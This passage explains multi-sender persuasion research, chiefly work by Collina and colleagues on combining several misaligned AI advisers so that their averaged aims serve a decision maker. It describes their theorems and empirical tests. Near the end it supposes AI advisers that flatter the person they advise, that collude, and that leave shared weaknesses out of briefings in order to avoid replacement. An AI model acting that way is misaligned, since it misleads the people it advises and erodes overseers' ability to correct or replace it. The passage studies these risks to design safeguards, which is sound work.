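The results for the company and the critic also depend on how they report. *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (Li and Norman, 2018) gives examples in which adding a briefer leaves the decision maker with less information. This can happen if the briefers report one after another, can't freely choose how their results depend on each other's, or choose their plans at random.

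The order of reporting is the easiest of these for a board to control. Suppose the board can also give a project to an outside firm, and does so when it is at least 90 percent sure that the project is good. The company gains a point for each project it runs itself and loses a point for each one the outside firm gets. The critic wants only to keep projects away from the company. With no critic, the company follows its usual plan, and the board learns which 40 projects are bad.

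Now suppose the critic reports after the company. If the company persuaded the board to let it run a group of projects, the critic would confirm a few of the good ones. The board would then give those to the outside firm and reject the rest, which is worse for the company than having every project rejected. So the company says nothing, and the critic, content with that, says nothing either. If the two reported at the same time, or the critic went first, the only equilibrium would be full disclosure. Li and Norman (2021) prove in *Sequential persuasion* that adding a briefer who reports first can't make the equilibrium less informative. A board that can't arrange simultaneous reports should therefore have the new briefer report before the company.

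### Aims that average to the board's own

Most advisers care about more than winning or blocking approvals. Collina and colleagues ask when several misaligned AI systems can give a user the benefit of a perfectly aligned one. With a single misaligned system, the user may do no better than if she acted on her prior alone. In their model, the user knows each system's conversation rule before she questions the systems and acts. The systems all have the same information, and the user may know things that they don't.

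Their main condition concerns the systems' aims as a group. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's payoff from action $a$ in state $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ the payoff of system $i$. There must be weights $w_i$, none of them negative and summing to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and state

$$\Bigl|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

Some weighted mix of the systems' aims must come within $\varepsilon$ of the user's own. The user doesn't need to know the weights. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, whose aims each combine good treatment with a bias toward one manufacturer's drugs. Because each drug has only one manufacturer, the commercial biases cancel, and the average of the systems' aims matches the doctor's.

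Suppose the company and the critic each gain one point for every correct decision the board makes. The company also gains two points for every approval, and the critic loses two.

| Decision | Board | Company | Critic | Average of company and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a good project | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Reject a good project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve a bad project | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
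| Reject a bad project | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The company prefers approval for every project and the critic prefers rejection, so neither would fully inform the board if it were the only briefer. But the average of their aims equals the board's, and $\varepsilon$ is zero.

Suppose the board is about to approve the usual 60 projects, half of them bad. If someone revealed the truth, the board would reject the 30 bad ones. The company would lose 30 points and the critic would gain 90, so the two advisers' average gain would be 30, the same as the board's. Whenever the truth would help the board, the advisers' average gain must be positive, so at least one of them gains and has a reason to reveal it. If the board were about to reject all 100 projects, revealing the truth would gain the company 90 points and the critic would lose 30.

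The company's bonus and the critic's penalty can be any size, and they needn't be equal. If the bonus were two points and the penalty one, a mix of the two aims with twice as much weight on the critic's would equal the board's aim.

Two advisers who both favor approval fail the condition. If their bonuses are two and three points, every mix of them is at least two. Revealing the truth about the 60 projects would lose them 30 and 60 points respectively, so neither does it, and the company's usual plan remains an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because neither adviser can undo the other's disclosure, but both prefer the usual plan. The board might still benefit a little from having two such advisers. Wu (2017), in *Non-Competing Persuaders*, finds that when persuaders all want the same action and run independent tests, there are always some equilibria in which the decision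 maker gains.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The original company and critic disclose everything even though they fall far short of it. They care only about approvals and rejections, so no mix of their aims gives any weight to being right.

The company in the running example doesn't care about correct decisions, but the board can choose a critic whose aims, combined with the company's, match its own. Suppose the critic gains a point for each bad project the board rejects, loses a point for each bad project it approves, and gets nothing for good projects. Adding the critic's points to the company's one point per approval gives exactly the board's score. Because the board usually can't tell whether a rejected project was bad, it could drop the reward and instead deduct two points from the critic for each approved project that turns out bad. The critic's incentives would be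 the same, because it can't change how many projects are bad.

### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, all of which require the condition on aims. The results hold in every equilibrium, so the user doesn't have to rely on reaching a good one.

| What the user does | What else must hold | How far she can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every system and acts on the best estimate | An aligned system could show her which action is best | $2\varepsilon$ below what an aligned system would give her |
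| States her honest estimates in every round, then usually but not always picks the action that looks best | Her information and the systems' information overlap in a particular way | $2\varepsilon$, plus errors of estimation and choice, below the best possible with everyone's information |
| Tests every system, then uses only the best one | Nothing more | $2\varepsilon$ below what an aligned system would give her |

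The first result generalizes the argument about the 60 projects. In an equilibrium, no system would gain by switching to the rule an aligned system would use. The outcome would be the same whichever system switched, so the switch can't raise the weighted average of the systems' payoffs either. That average is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so she can't be more than $2\varepsilon$ worse off than with an aligned system.

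The second result covers a less calculating user, who chooses each action with a probability that rises with its estimated payoff. Economists call this *quantal response*. The result requires her information and the systems' to be substitutes, meaning roughly that each is worth less once she has the other. The guarantee is weak for conversations of realistic length. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the paper's formula requires about 60 trillion rounds to bring the main estimation error for a yes-or-no decision down to 0.1 with a 90 percent chance of success. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds than this worst-case figure, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

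The third result is the most useful for a board choosing a supplier. If the board picks the system whose briefings lead to the best decisions, any system can win the contract by offering the briefings an aligned system would give. At least one system would gain by doing so whenever the current winner falls more than $2\varepsilon$ short of that standard. This works only if the losing systems' payoffs still depend on what the board decides. A supplier that cares only about its own sales has different reasons to compete.

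### Tests on ethics, films and opinion polls

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixes of real models come closer to a person's aims than any single model. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the user, then made 100 imperfect copies by rewording the prompt. The best weighted mix of all 100 had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single copy. For films, where real viewers' average ratings stood in for the user, the best mix had about 71 percent less error, or 75 percent less if the weights didn't have to sum to 1.

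A plain average did much worse, and for films it was worse than the best single copy. When the weights could have any sum, the mixes used only about 18 of the 100 copies for ethics and 26 for films. Results were similar when the copies had distinct outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or of fans of different kinds of film.

The third test compared real people's answers to opinion polls on subjects such as gender, race and climate with the answers of nine language models. For each of four surveys, the researchers sampled 50 respondents and looked for the mix of models whose answers were closest to each person's. The best mix consistently came closer than the best single model, and the fit generally improved as they added models.

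These results support the idea behind the condition more than the condition itself. The first two theorems need the mix to be close for every action and state, but the tests measured average error. The third theorem needs closeness only on average, over the outcomes that matter in equilibrium. In the ethics test, the same model played both the user and the advisers, so any bias built into that model could not show up as a difference between them.

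The researchers also simulated the third arrangement with five or six advisers and a few states. Each adviser started with the plan it liked best, and the user picked the one that served her best. The others then took turns offering plans that were better for themselves and the user, until none could. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff was never below the theorem's bound. In most cases, adding a second adviser brought a significant improvement.

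### What can undermine the guarantees

Averaging across several systems reduces their independent errors but not the biases they share. If each system's aim equals the board's plus random error that averages zero, a formula in the paper shows that about 254 systems are enough for a 95 percent chance that their plain average is within 0.1 of the board's aim. But if every system favors approval by the same amount, adding more systems doesn't reduce that bias. Systems from one developer, or trained on similar data, may well share biases. In the farming cooperative trial, the agent nearly always made the same choices when it wasn't assigned opinions, so using several copies of it would have added very little disagreement.

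Wanting to please the reader could be a bias of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that knows more than the person it advises and cares about both accuracy and how well off that person feels. It tilts its advice toward what the person would like to believe. A person who understands this can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but still learns less because the AI's messages respond less to the facts. Anyone who underestimates the tilt takes the AI's agreement as stronger evidence than it is. If a leader hired several such advisers, they would all tilt toward that leader's hopes, so comparing their advice wouldn't remove the tilt. The leader would need at least one adviser with no wish to please, or one that wants to please somebody with opposite hopes.

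The board can also choose an AI critic's instructions more easily than its aims. It can reward the critic for exposing bad projects, but the theorems depend on the critic's actual aims. If the board could reliably set an AI's aims, it could build an aligned adviser instead of relying on a critic.

Collusion is less dangerous when the advisers' aims average to the board's. If the company and the critic in the table agreed to maximize their total points, they would disclose everything, because their total is twice the board's score. A deal would hurt the board only if it gave one adviser's points more than three times the weight of the other's. The danger is greater when the advisers share an aim that the board lacks, as the two attorneys did. For example, two AI systems that both wanted to avoid replacement might each prefer to leave their shared weaknesses out of the briefings.

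The advisers also have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues describe a prosecutor and a defense attorney whose aims add up to the judge's, but who each plan as if the other didn't exist. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, so the prosecutor expects a conviction without any evidence and offers none. The defense attorney arranges for half of the guilty to be reported as innocent. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, the same as with no evidence. If each attorney had planned for the other, they would have revealed everything. A board that wants its advisers to compete should therefore tell them about each other.

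The board has to know every adviser's reporting plan and combine the reports correctly, which is harder with five plans than with one. The third arrangement is easier for the board, which only has to measure how good its decisions are with each adviser. That still requires test projects whose quality the board knows from another source.

Finally, the guarantees describe equilibria, and real advisers may not reach one. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024), by Safwan Hossain and colleagues, shows that finding one briefer's best response to the others is NP-hard in general and that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for either. The researchers used neural networks to find approximate equilibria that suit the briefers better than full disclosure does. The hardness results don't apply to a case as simple as the board's, where an adviser can work out its best response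 by counting projects. For larger decisions, a board can't assume that its advisers will compete as the theorems require, so it would have to check whether they expose each other's omissions.
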